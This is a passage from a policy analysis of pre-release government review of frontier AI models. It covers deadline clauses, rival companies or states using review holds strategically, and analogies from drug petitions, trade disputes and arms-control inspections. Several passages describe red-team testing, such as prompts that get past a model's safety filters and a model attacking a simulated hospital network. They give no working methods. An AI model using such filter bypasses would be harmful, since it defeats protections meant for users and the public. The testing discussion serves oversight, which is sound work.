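The proposal also assumes that officials have suitable legal authority. If testers find a serious danger that no law clearly covers, officials must either allow the model's release or stretch a law written for something else. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive branch power to temporarily restrict models, with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and a possible override by Congress. De Mooy's default would be much safer if officials had such a power.

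### When release by default is dangerous

Under De Mooy's rule, the government can stop a dangerous model if it knows about the danger. A reviewer that hasn't finished testing may not know, and the model would then be released by default, just like one that had passed every test.

In the review-length example, each day of delay costs $20 million, so holding a model for ten more days costs $200 million. With the better tests, those ten days remove about 63% of the remaining danger. If a serious flaw would cause $20 billion in harm, the extra ten days are worth it when the chance of such a flaw is above about 1.6%.

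| Testing done by day 30 | Chance that a serious flaw remains | Harm that ten more days would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $632 million |
| 10 days | 1.8% | $233 million |
| 30 days | 0.25% | $31 million |

Release is clearly right if there have been 30 days of real testing, and clearly wrong if there has been none. If the flaw could cause $2 trillion in harm, waiting would be the better choice in all three cases. Publishing a model's weights would make a mistaken release permanent.

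But if untested models stay on hold, an official can block one just by leaving it untested. This is the easiest strategic hold to carry out and the hardest to prove. The law can reduce both risks by quickly reassigning overdue cases to someone else, and by allowing release without a decision only when the developer could still withdraw the model.

### A model clause

The clause below assumes that Congress has made the review mandatory, as an article in War on the Rocks urged in July 2026. The danger level in paragraph 4 follows a recommendation in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* to publish criteria that separate a fixable bug from a national security emergency. The numbers in the clause are starting points.

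1. *Limit.* The reviewer shall decide within 30 days of receiving a complete submission. It shall clear the model, clear it with conditions, or refuse release until the developer fixes a named flaw, and shall give written reasons.
2. *Extension.* The reviewer may extend the limit once, by up to 10 days, if by day 24 it gives the developer a specific finding and a list of the tests it still needs. A shortage of staff is not a reason.
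3. *Escalation.* If the reviewer has not decided in time, the case passes that day to a named official outside the reviewing agencies, who shall decide within five days.
4. *Expiry.* If the official has not decided either, the developer may release the model on computers it controls. A model above the published danger level, or one whose weights the developer intends to publish, remains on hold. A court shall lift that hold within 10 days of the developer's request unless the government presents evidence of danger.
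5. *No restart.* Withdrawing and resubmitting the same model does not restart the clock.

The longest wait without a decision is 45 days, or 55 if the case goes to court on the day the official's time runs out. Fifty-five days is longer than the median model's lead, but the wait would be that long only if the reviewer, the official and the government's lawyers were all slow.

**A clean model.** A developer submits a model on 1 March and expects to be ready on 26 March. The testers find nothing serious and circulate a draft on day 22. No agency objects by day 24, so the reviewer clears the model on 25 March and the net delay is zero. The expiry rule never applies, although it gives the reviewer a reason to finish.

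**An unresolved finding.** On day 20, a version of the model without safeguards breaks into a simulated hospital network in three of 20 attempts. The testers don't yet know whether the public version's filters would stop it. On day 23 the reviewer sends the developer this finding and a list of four tests, which moves the limit to day 40. If the filters block the attacks, the reviewer clears the model. If they fail, the reviewer refuses release until the developer fixes them, and the fixed version needs only a short comparison test. If the results are still unclear on day 40, the official has until day 45 to decide. Because 15% of the attempts in the first test succeeded, the official would have good reason to require stronger filters before release.

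**An overloaded reviewer.** Five models arrive in the same week and the centre has only three teams, so testing of the fourth model doesn't begin until day 20. The reviewer can't extend the deadline because it has no finding. On day 30 the official receives a model with 10 days of testing, which the figures above put close to the point where waiting and releasing do equal harm. The official could clear it on condition that the developer hosts it, limits its use at first and lets the testers continue. If the fifth model hasn't been tested at all, the official should be much more reluctant to clear it, and five more days is too short to test it properly. If the official doesn't decide by day 35, this model would be released automatically, provided it was hosted and below the danger level. The clause is weakest in this case because the developer's own tests might be the only evidence that the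 model is below that level. Hiring two more teams would help more than any change to the wording.

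## Preventing companies from using review against rivals

A reviewer has to listen to outsiders who report dangers in an AI model, and some of those outsiders will be the developer's competitors. Under the model clause above, the reviewer can extend a review by up to 10 days if it has a specific finding by day 24, and a rival could supply that finding on day 23. If the rival does this to damage the developer, the extension is a strategic hold, even if the reviewer acts in good faith.

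### Why a complaint can pay even when it usually fails

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways a company can hurt a competitor. The company can sell below cost until the competitor gives up, losing money now in the hope of profits later, or it can raise the competitor's costs. Raising the competitor's costs doesn't require an early loss, and it is profitable even if the competitor stays in the market, because a company with higher costs soon sells less. For example, a mandatory product standard may shut rivals out and cost the company that sponsors it almost nothing.

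Their model has one dominant company and many small competitors. The tactic pays if it raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant company's own average cost. The price rises by

Δ*m* / (1 + *ε*/((1 − *σ*)*ε*ₛ))

where Δ*m* is the increase in the competitors' cost of making one more unit, *σ* is the dominant company's market share, and *ε* and *ε*ₛ measure how strongly buyers and the small competitors respond to price. With half the market and both responses equal to 1, the price rises by a third of Δ*m*. A rule that adds $3 a unit to competitors' costs therefore pays if it adds less than $1 to the dominant company's own.

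The leading AI developers are few and large, so this model fits them loosely. Delay is also simpler than a cost increase, since a developer under a hold can't sell its new model at any price. A complaint that might cause a hold pays when

*q* × *D* × *g* > *k* + *f*

Here *q* is the chance that the complaint causes a hold, *D* is the length of the hold in days, and *g* is the complainant's gain per day. The cost of complaining is *k*, and *f* is the expected penalty, or the chance of punishment multiplied by its size.

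In the earlier example, rivals together gained $3 million a day from a hold. If one of them got half of that, a 30-day hold would earn it $45 million. Preparing the complaint might require $500,000 for lawyers and testers. Without a penalty, the complaint would then be profitable on average if the chance of a hold was above 1.1%.

The table applies the condition to a false complaint under four rules. The chances are illustrative.

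| Rule | Chance of a hold | Length | Expected gain | Cost plus expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any plausible complaint can start a hold | 10% | 30 days | $4.5 million | $0.5 million |
| The same, with a $20 million fine for the one abuser in ten who gets caught | 10% | 30 days | $4.5 million | $2.5 million |
| The reviewer must reproduce the flaw before any hold | 1% | 30 days | $0.45 million | $0.5 million |
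| The hold ends after three days unless the reviewer reproduces the flaw | 10% | 3 days | $0.45 million | $0.5 million |

The fine is too small to deter the false complaint; it would have to exceed $40 million. Requiring the reviewer to reproduce the flaw deters such complaints without any fine, and true complaints remain profitable. If a real flaw has an 80% chance of causing a 30-day hold, the rival that reports it can expect to gain $36 million. A good rule would keep this strong incentive to look for real flaws.

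### The 30-month stay on generic medicines

The best-documented evidence on this problem comes from the drug industry, because makers of brand-name drugs have so much to gain from delaying generic copies of their drugs. After generics go on sale, the price of most drugs eventually falls by 80% to 85%, according to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues, 2017). The paper uses the example of the hepatitis drug Sovaldi, which had US sales of $7.9 billion in 2014. Even if competition had cut its price by only 10%, a three-month delay would have been worth $198 million to its maker.

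The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 gives these companies one form of delay automatically. A generic maker that wants to sell before a patent expires must tell the patent holder why it thinks the patent is invalid or doesn't cover its product. If the patent holder sues within 45 days, the FDA normally can't give final approval for 30 months, unless the generic maker wins in court sooner. The patent holder doesn't have to show that it is likely to win.

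Companies could originally list another patent with the FDA while the first stay was running, sue again and get another 30-month stay. In 2003 Congress limited the stay to patents that the company had listed before the generic maker applied, which in practice means one stay per application. A company can still sue over a patent it lists later, but the lawsuit no longer stops the FDA from approving the generic.

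A single stay can delay a generic by much less than 30 months, because the FDA reviews the application during the stay. In Feldman and colleagues' sample, approval took just over four years on average, so a stay that began soon after the application would often have ended before the FDA was ready to approve the generic. The sample covers only generics that rivals had petitioned against, and these may have taken longer than most to approve.

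### Citizen petitions

Since the 1970s, anyone has been able to file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take or refrain from an action. Brand-name drug companies used these petitions to ask for more tests of generics. The FDA's practice was not to approve a generic until it had resolved the relevant petitions, according to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission, Plaintiff, v. Shire ViroPharma Inc., Defendant*. The FDA had to respond within 180 days, but a tentative reply was enough to meet that deadline, as Tyler explains in *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2020). One petition delayed generic versions of the insomnia drug Ambien by more than three years, at a cost of $3.1 billion, according to earlier research that Feldman and colleagues cite.

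In 2007, Congress tried to stop companies from using petitions to delay generic rivals by adding section 505(q) to the drug law. The FDA may no longer delay a generic because of a petition unless the delay is "necessary to protect the public health". It must take final action on the petition within 150 days (Congress cut the limit from 180 days in 2012), and nobody can extend that deadline, even with the petitioner's consent. Petitioners must certify when they learned of the problem they raise and that they didn't delay filing.

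*Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) examines the 124 petitions filed with the FDA under section 505(q) between 2011 and 2015. Brand-name companies were 108 of the 118 petitioners, or 92%. The FDA had decided 109 of the petitions on the substance and denied 100 of those, also 92%. It denied 98% of petitions filed within six months of the end of a patent or other legal protection, according to *Five Actions To Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (Carrier, 2018). Bayer filed one petition the day before the patent on its contraceptive device Mirena expired.

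Feldman and colleagues looked at a longer period and found 249 petitions from 2000 to 2012 that could have delayed a generic, or 14% of all petitions to the FDA. In 21% of the 158 cases where they could date the generic's approval, the petitioner had filed within six months of it, a larger share than in any other six-month period. Late filing matters because an early petition may cause no net delay.

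This timing is suggestive but doesn't prove that the petitions caused delay. Filing dates did not differ significantly from an even spread when measured as a share of each generic's total approval time. Feldman and colleagues reply that honest petitioners should file early, since petitions often concern defects that were in the application from the start.

A deadline for each petition also doesn't prevent a company from filing several. Purdue petitioned against a generic version of OxyContin in July 2012, filed again on the same subject in August and withdrew the first petition in October. The FDA denied the second petition 191 days after the first was filed, 41 days longer than the 150-day limit for a single petition.

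### How far the researchers and the FDA disagree

In its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*, the FDA reported that petitions had delayed none of the 841 generics and similar products it approved in the year to September 2023. It received only four petitions under section 505(q) that year. The report was the latest of its kind on the FDA's *Annual CDER Reports to Congress* page in July 2026. Carrier counts ten delayed approvals in the agency's reports for 2008 to 2015.

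The FDA's definition of delay explains much of the gap between these figures and the researchers' complaints. If the FDA answers a petition within 150 days, it counts no delay. It also counts none if the generic isn't ready for approval when the 150 days end, even if the petition took reviewers away from the application and made it late. The reports therefore leave out the delay that worries Carrier and Feldman. But neither researcher has measured that delay directly, because the FDA doesn't say when it would have approved each generic without the petition.

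Part of the difference between the denial rates comes from how mixed answers are counted. The FDA reports that it denied 71% of the 265 petitions it resolved from 2008 to 2023, granted 4% and gave mixed answers to 22%, while petitioners withdrew the rest. Carrier and Minniti read 23 mixed answers and judged that 17 were effectively denials. In one, the FDA refused every request for more tests of a generic eye drug but "granted" a request to disclose the testing methods it would accept. If the same proportion of the FDA's 58 mixed answers were effectively denials, the denial rate excluding withdrawals would rise to about 90%.

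The two sides also describe different years. The FDA resolved 28 of these petitions in 2017 and three in 2023. In 2019 it issued guidance explaining how it would identify petitions meant mainly to delay, and promised to refer them to the FTC. The agency thinks this may have helped. This form of abuse was probably serious in the 2000s and seems much rarer now, although companies may have switched to other tactics.

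A 2020 study from the University of California, San Francisco, estimated that four "baseless" petitions cost society $1.9 billion, according to Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023). Some of that is probably a transfer from patients and insurers to drug companies rather than a loss to society.

### The ViroPharma case

ViroPharma sold Vancocin capsules, an antibiotic for a life-threatening gut infection. The capsules had no patent protection, and from 2004 to 2009 they brought in all of the company's net revenue. In February 2006 the FDA told a generic maker that it could use laboratory tests of how its capsules dissolved to show that they were equivalent to Vancocin. Over the next six years, ViroPharma made 43 filings with the FDA and brought three lawsuits, arguing that generic makers should run expensive trials in patients.

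ViroPharma kept filing with the FDA after sixteen independent experts unanimously rejected its position in August 2009, according to the FTC complaint quoted in FDA Law Blog's *The FTC Takes Action for Alleged Anticompetitive Citizen Petitioning Activities* (2017). In April 2012 the FDA denied the company's citizen petition as unsupported and approved three generic versions of its drug Vancocin. ViroPharma lost 70% of its Vancocin sales within a few months. The FTC alleged that the campaign had cost patients and other buyers hundreds of millions of dollars.

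The FTC didn't sue until February 2017. By then Shire had bought ViroPharma and sold Vancocin. Shire (2017) called the case "wholly without merit" and pointed out that the petitioning had ended before the purchase. The statute the FTC relied on lets it go straight to court only when a company "is violating" or "is about to violate" the law. A trial court dismissed the case because the conduct was long past, and an appeals court agreed in 2019 (Justia, *Federal Trade Commission v. Shire ViroPharma Inc*, 2019). Neither court decided whether ViroPharma's filings were an abuse.

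Tyler, a lawyer who represents drug companies, concludes that the FTC must now act while a company is still petitioning or use its own slower tribunal. Acting early is difficult because the FTC may have to prove that a petition is baseless before the FDA has ruled on it.

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and since the 1960s US courts have held that a company doesn't break antitrust law by asking officials to act against a competitor, even if it wants to destroy that competitor. The exception is a "sham" petition. Under the Supreme Court's test, a single lawsuit is a sham only if no reasonable person could have expected to win it and the company meant to hurt its rival through the process itself rather than its result. Courts can look more broadly at a long series of filings.

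Legal protection for complaints to the government has to cover selfish motives, because a company can want to hurt a rival and still be right about the rival's product. If every failed complaint risked an antitrust judgment, even companies with good evidence would keep quiet. But the right to complain doesn't entitle a company to have its rival delayed while the government considers the complaint. Section 505(q) already separates the right to complain from the delay, and a law on AI review could do the same.

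### How a developer could slow a rival's model

The most direct way for a company to use review against a rival is to report a safeguard failure. Its security team might find a prompt that gets past the rival's filters and send it to the government just before the rival's launch. The report may be accurate and still misleading, for instance if the same prompt works on every model or produces only information found in textbooks.

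Private advice to officials is harder to see. Some AI executives talk to the President directly, as Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk did in May. An executive could, without filing anything, suggest that a competitor's next model deserves a closer look.

Companies can also influence which models need a review, for example by commenting on draft rules, as three of the largest developers did on the US framework. An established developer could support expensive security rules that it already meets, like the product standard in Salop and Scheffman's example, or argue for a threshold that its rival's model exceeds but its own doesn't.

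A lawsuit is the slowest and most visible way to delay a rival. A US court that blocks a product before trial normally makes the plaintiff post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. In the earlier example, a 30-day hold costs the developer $120 million, so a bond of that size would discourage most false claims. A complaint to a reviewer needs no bond, but requiring one would silence small companies and academics. That is a good reason to limit the hold instead.

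No public evidence shows that an AI company has tried to have a rival's model held. Amazon's June 2026 report on Fable 5 comes closest, but it doesn't show that Amazon was trying to have the model held. In 2024 Musk, whose company xAI competed with OpenAI, asked a court to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, which would have hampered OpenAI without holding back a model.

The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Researchers could study drug petitions because the FDA publishes them, but reports about AI models usually stay private. The US framework is also only a few months old. Companies clearly have an incentive to abuse the process, so the safeguards are worth having before anyone shows that a company has done so.

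### Competitors also find real flaws

Feldman and colleagues consider banning competitors from petitioning against generics. They call the idea simple but also "simplistic", because drug companies can argue that they know the drug best and are the first to see problems.

Some petitions raise real problems. In 2011 two companies asked the FDA not to approve new oxycodone painkillers unless they met limits on impurities that might damage DNA. The FDA turned down some of their other requests but agreed that makers must meet specific limits or show that the impurities were unlikely to cause cancer. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports at least seven cases in which the FDA found a delay necessary to protect public health.

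The case for listening to competitors is probably stronger in AI. Rival developers employ many of the people best at breaking models and have the computing power to try thousands of attacks. Government testers with a few weeks can't match that. An attack that works on one company's model may also work on another's, so a developer that has just repaired its own model knows what to try on a competitor's.

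Checking weak complaints would take a manageable amount of time. If 8% of complaints held up, as with the drug petitions, a reviewer would check about 12 to find one real problem. At four person-days per complaint, that would take about 50 person-days, half the work assumed earlier for a full review of one model.

Feldman and colleagues think the most effective remedy may be a "band plays on" rule, under which the FDA keeps working towards approving a generic drug while it considers a competitor's petition. Part of their argument is that the brand-name drug is already on sale, so a problem that affects both drugs can't be urgent enough to block only the generic. That reasoning doesn't always apply to AI, because a new model may have abilities that no model on sale has. A regulator reviewing AI models could follow the same rule for most complaints but would need an exception for severe dangers.

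### Testing the safeguards

**Certified disclosure.** Complainants could be required to certify who paid for their tests, whether they sell or invest in competing models, and when they found the flaw. The drug rules suggest that this won't deter much. Before 2007, the average petition arrived 51% of the way through a generic's approval. Afterwards, with certification in force, it arrived more than 60% of the way through, though faster FDA answers may explain some of that change. Reviewers could still use the disclosures to decide which results to check most carefully, provided that the disclosures cover funders. Otherwise a company could complain through a consultant. Employees who report their own company should be able to keep their names secret from everyone except the reviewer.

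**Telling the developer first.** Security researchers commonly tell a software company about a flaw before anyone else and allow time, often 90 days, for a repair. A 30-day review can't allow that long, but two days might be enough to block a prompt that gets past a filter. The developer could then fix the flaw without a hold, which lowers *q* for trivial complaints. But the developer may block only the example it receives and leave the underlying weakness in place, so the complainant should send the evidence to the reviewer at the same time, and the reviewer should try variations after the repair.

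**A severity scale.** Published levels would prevent a minor flaw from causing a major delay. They might look like this:

| Level | Example | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The model gives offensive answers | None |
| Fixable | A prompt gets past a filter but yields only textbook information | Release goes ahead, with a date for the repair |
| Serious | The model repeatedly produces working attacks on hospital software | Hold of up to three days while the reviewer tries to reproduce it |
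| Emergency | A serious flaw in a model whose weights the developer is about to publish | Immediate hold, with a first check by the reviewer within 24 hours |

The reviewer must assign the level, because a rival would call everything an emergency. If the reviewer confirms a serious flaw, the ordinary rules on extension and refusal apply. If it can't reproduce the flaw within three days, the hold ends but testing can continue. Some real dangers will take longer than that to reproduce, so the reviewer needs enough staff to start testing at once.

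When a company reports a flaw in a rival's new model, the reviewer can run the same test on comparable models, including the reporting company's own. Suppose the reported attack succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts on the new model and 11 of 20 on the reporting company's model. With so few attempts, the margin of error on the difference is about 31 percentage points, so the test gives no reason to hold back only the new model. A company that knows the reviewer will make this comparison takes a risk by reporting a flaw that its own products share.

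This safeguard has two weaknesses. A rival can spend weeks adapting an attack to one model, which will then look worse than models nobody has targeted, so the reviewer should allow some time to adapt the attack to each model. An attack can also succeed equally often against two models but be more dangerous against one, because getting past the filters matters more when the model behind them is better at hacking. The comparison should therefore cover what each model can do once the attack has succeeded.

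**Penalties for bad faith.** The FDA can dismiss a petition without a full answer if the petitioner's main purpose was delay and the petition raises no valid issue on its face. By early 2018 the agency had never used this power, which Carrier blamed on the high standard. An AI law would do better to punish conduct a reviewer can prove, such as inventing results, signing a false certificate or concealing tests that contradict the complaint. A company that repeats a rejected claim without new evidence could lose its right to a quick answer.

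Penalizing complainants merely for being wrong would drive away the most useful ones. A university researcher gains nothing from a hold, so even a small risk of a fine is a reason to stay silent. Only companies with a financial interest in the outcome should face large fines, and only for deliberate deception.

Deadlines for the reviewer can also delay more urgent work. Section 505(q) sets a deadline for petitions against generics, which makes the FDA answer them ahead of others that may raise more important safety concerns. The FDA says it has met the deadline partly by taking staff off other work. An AI reviewer should handle complaints in order of severity and limit how many each company can have open at once, with an exception for emergencies.

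Carrier wants the FDA to publish every section 505(q) petition, along with its filing date, the time the FDA spent on it and how long it delayed the generic drug. A reviewer of AI systems could publish the same details about complaints after each launch, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. The reviewer should also disclose informal approaches from competitors, because a company doesn't need to file a complaint if a phone call gets the same result.

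## Preventing governments from using review against foreign competitors

A government that runs the review can delay a foreign developer directly, while a company has to persuade a reviewer to delay its rival. The government can understaff the review office, keep asking questions or never decide, and the developer may never receive a refusal it can challenge. Governments also have legitimate reasons to examine some foreign products more closely, so outsiders often can't tell whether a delay is meant to hold back a competitor or to allow a careful check.

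### The customs post at Poitiers

In October 1982, France required all imported video recorders to clear customs in Poitiers, an inland town with a customs staff of eight, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *French barricades thrown up to ease the import inflow*. Importers had been using the port of Le Havre and Charles de Gaulle airport. The order did not ban any imports and applied to recorders from every country, though about three-quarters came from Japan. French officials told the newspaper that they wanted to reduce the trade deficit and were retaliating against other countries' import restrictions.

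Japan's complaint, in GATT's *Communauté économique européenne* (1982), gave these figures for French imports of Japanese recorders:

| Period in 1982 | Recorders | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| August | 53,013 | 1,710 |
| 22 October to 7 November | 14,500 | 853 |
| 8 to 30 November | 900 | 39 |

The August figure comes from French statistics and the others from Japanese ones, and August may have been unusually busy, but neither is likely to explain a fall of about 98%. Some of the fall came from exporters giving up. Papers Past's *Videos concession?* reports that Matsushita, Japan's largest producer, stopped sending one of its brands to France.

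The British MP Austin Mitchell asked whether Britain would route its own imports through a single inspection point, and suggested Grimsby. The trade minister replied that this would "almost certainly" break Britain's international obligations (Hansard, *Video recorders imports*).

Legal action didn't end the hold. The European Commission opened proceedings against France, and Japan complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO's rules. The WTO's official record of the case, *EEC*, lists only one outcome, "Consultations held".

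Bargaining had more effect. In early 1983 Japan agreed to limit its exports to the European Community for three years, with a minimum price and a ceiling of 4.55 million recorders in the first year, according to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1983). France kept the Poitiers rule despite this agreement, but lifted it in late April, immediately after the Japanese company JVC agreed to let Thomson-Brandt, a French state-owned manufacturer, make its recorders in France. TV Digest (1983) reported that the French government credited the rule with an important part in persuading JVC.

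French officials had a reason to exaggerate their success. JVC and Thomson might have reached a deal anyway, because they were already partners in a Berlin factory and Thomson had just failed to buy the German manufacturer Grundig. The delay also continued after the rule ended. About 200,000 recorders were still in warehouses at Poitiers, and officials planned to release them over four to five months to avoid flooding the market.

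A deadline alone wouldn't stop a government from using review to delay foreign models, as France delayed imported video recorders in 1982 by sending them all through a small customs office in Poitiers. A government could send every foreign model to a two-person office that took weeks to register a submission, with the deadline running only from registration. The rules should therefore put foreign and domestic models in the same queue, with the same testers.

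### When a delay breaks trade law

In a later WTO case, EC–Biotech, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003 that the European Communities (EC), as the WTO then called the EU, had stopped approving genetically modified products. The EC had an approval law and was still accepting applications, and it "categorically denied" imposing a moratorium, according to the case summary in WTO (2006).

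A WTO panel concluded that the European Communities (EC) had a general moratorium in practice on approving genetically modified products from June 1999 to August 2003, although no EC body had formally adopted one. In June 1999, five member states declared that they would block approvals until the EC passed new rules on labelling and tracing these products. According to InforMEA, a United Nations treaty database, applications then stalled because of action or inaction by those governments, the European Commission or both.

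The panel applied the SPS Agreement, the WTO's rules on food safety and on animal and plant health. Annex C requires governments to carry out and complete approval procedures "without undue delay". The panel judged whether a delay was undue by whether officials had a legitimate reason for it, not by its length alone. It didn't accept that the EC could delay every application because its existing law seemed inadequate or because the science was still developing. Governments could easily use both excuses to delay an AI review.

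Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, from a group that supports biotech crops, reports undue delays for 24 of the 27 products considered. However, the panel treated the moratorium as a decision about procedure rather than a health measure, so it didn't consider whether scientific evidence justified it. Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, which is more critical of the complainants' case, points out that their other claims against the general moratorium failed and that some moratoria may still be lawful.

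The case was also very slow:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2003 | The WTO establishes the panel |
| 4 March 2004 | The panel's members take up the case, normally a six-month job |
| 29 September 2006 | The panel's report comes out, nearly 31 months later |
| 21 November 2006 | WTO members adopt the report, which nobody has appealed |

The whole process took more than three years, about 24 times as long as the median AI model stays in the lead. By then the EC had approved a relevant product, so the panel recommended no action on the general moratorium. WTO rulings also don't normally compensate companies for past losses.

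The SPS Agreement doesn't cover AI models, so countries would need a new agreement to apply the same test to them. The test is worth copying because it lets reviewers take longer when they have found something. An AI agreement would need a much faster panel, perhaps one that had to decide within ten days whether the reviewer had given a legitimate reason.

### China's merger reviews and export licences

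China can review a merger between two foreign companies if they sell enough in China. Three American purchases of chip or software companies ran into long waits there:

| Deal | What is documented | What observers infer |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm and NXP, a Dutch chipmaker | Qualcomm announced the deal in October 2016 and had every other approval it needed by early 2018. It gave up in July 2018 and paid NXP $2 billion. | China withheld approval because of its tariff dispute with Washington. |
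| Intel and Tower, an Israeli chipmaker | Intel announced the $5.4 billion deal in February 2022. It gave up in August 2023, saying approvals had not come in time, and paid Tower $353 million. | China held up the deal in response to US chip controls. |
| Synopsys and Ansys, two US software companies | The companies announced the $35 billion deal in January 2024. China approved it with conditions on 14 July 2025. | China waited for Washington to lift restrictions on chip-design software. |

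The evidence of political motive is strongest in the Qualcomm case. In December 2018, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Argentina, the White House announced that Xi was open to approving the deal if Qualcomm proposed it again. If this is accurate, competition law wasn't the only obstacle. But the White House isn't a neutral source, and China's regulator had said in July that Qualcomm's proposed concessions didn't solve the competition problems. Qualcomm had also restarted the review itself in April by withdrawing and refiling its application.

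In the Synopsys case, the evidence of a political motive is mostly the timing. In late May 2025, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of chip-design software to China. The Financial Times reported in June that China was delaying the company's merger. The US lifted the restrictions on 2 July, and China approved the deal 12 days later. The regulator may also have had competition concerns, because it required the companies to protect Chinese customers' contracts, which is a common merger condition.

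China's export licences for rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, are another form of leverage. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, China began requiring licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Officials have 45 working days, or nine weeks, to decide on an application. In May, China's exports of rare-earth magnets were about 74% lower than a year earlier, and some foreign car factories had to stop work because they lacked parts.

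A new licensing system can cause a sharp drop in exports even if officials work as fast as they can, and some of these metals have military uses. China's later bargaining over its controls is better evidence that it used them as leverage. It announced wider controls in October 2025, then suspended them for a year in November as part of a truce with the United States. American export licensing also has long delays, so this problem isn't unique to China.

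Two other cases rest on unnamed sources. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Chinese customs officers had stepped up checks on Nvidia chips at major ports. In January 2026, Reuters reported that customs had told agents not to let Nvidia's H200 chips in, though China had published no such ban. If the reports are right, these measures may help explain why many chips that Washington had licensed for China hadn't been shipped by May 2026.

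In the other case, Apple chose the Chinese company Alibaba as a partner for AI features on iPhones in China, which Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025. In June, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator was holding up approval because of tensions with Washington. Apple hadn't launched the features there by the end of that year, and the regulator gave no public reason. Of these cases, this one most resembles a strategic hold on an AI product, but it is also one of the least well documented.

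Requiring regulators to give dated reasons would help in all these cases. A regulator with a real objection could show when it first raised the problem, and a company could point to months when the regulator asked it no questions.

### Making an ally wait its turn

Governments can also use the order of reviews against a friendly country's testers. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were asked to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to Kelly, the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. It concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September.

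Officials said they wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Their other reason was that "they're American companies". The first reason is a reasonable argument for a short head start. But British hospitals and banks have software flaws too, and they would have less time to fix them.

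Even a short delay could leave UK AISI no time to test a model before launch. It had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. If American testers had used the last eight days before each launch and the launch dates had stayed the same, UK AISI would have had none. Nobody has published how many days it lost in September. It could use the public versions after launch, but it would still have needed the developers' help to test versions without safeguards.

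The policy may have been in place before September, since the official said it applied to "every new frontier model". If so, it could also explain why Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without British testing, though no public evidence links the two.

On 11 October, 17 days after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and that developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) had no immediate confirmation from the White House or either company, but UK AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which fits the report. By the time of the reversal, all three models were already on sale.

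Allies could avoid this problem by starting their tests on the same day and sharing the results, as the American and British institutes did in 2024. If the developer's home government needs extra time first to protect its own systems, their agreement could limit the head start to five days. Two 30-day reviews would then take 35 days instead of 60.

### How arms control limits abusive inspections

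Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that suspects another of breaking the treaty can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in that country, declared or not. The accused government can't refuse. These inspections make cheating riskier, but a hostile government could also use them to harass a rival or look for industrial secrets.

The time limits come from Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and from the treaty's Verification Annex, which appears in FAS's *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. For an undeclared site, they are:

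| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| The treaty organisation acknowledges the request | 1 hour |
| Its Executive Council can stop the inspection | 12 hours after receiving the request |
| The accused government gets notice | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country |
| Inspectors arrive at the edge of the site | 36 hours after reaching the country |
| They get inside the area named in the request | 108 hours after reaching the country |
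| The inspection ends | 84 hours, unless the accused government agrees to more |
| The final report is ready | 30 days after the inspection |

An inspection can therefore end within eight days of the inspectors' arrival, even if the accused government uses all the time it is allowed. The 108 hours include up to 72 hours of argument over the boundary of the site, and the government could use that time to remove evidence. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, it must therefore start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Inspectors take over the monitoring when they reach the site, but they may not unreasonably disrupt the site's normal work.

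The Executive Council can cancel an inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41), and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. A few allies of the accused government therefore can't block an inspection, but the Council can reject an absurd accusation within half a day.

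**Managed access.** On site, the accused government can cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular substances are present, and let inspectors choose a sample of buildings instead of entering them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hides is unrelated to the accusation. No inspector may come from the accusing or the accused country.

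**Checking for abuse afterwards.** The Council reviews the final report and decides whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection. If so, it considers whether the accuser should pay some of the costs. The treaty sets no automatic penalty, which is probably wise because an honest accuser can be wrong.

Nobody knows how well these safeguards work. The OPCW, which enforces the treaty, reported in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no country had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty came into force in 1997. The safeguards may have deterred abusive requests, but governments have avoided making serious ones too. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting an inspection. Governments may fear an inconclusive result, a retaliatory request or the exposure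 of their intelligence sources.

Countries have instead asked the OPCW for other kinds of investigation, including in Syria. It's also doubtful that the OPCW could meet the deadlines for challenge inspections. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states still hadn't told it where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 hadn't given it any information on which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

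### A challenge procedure for AI

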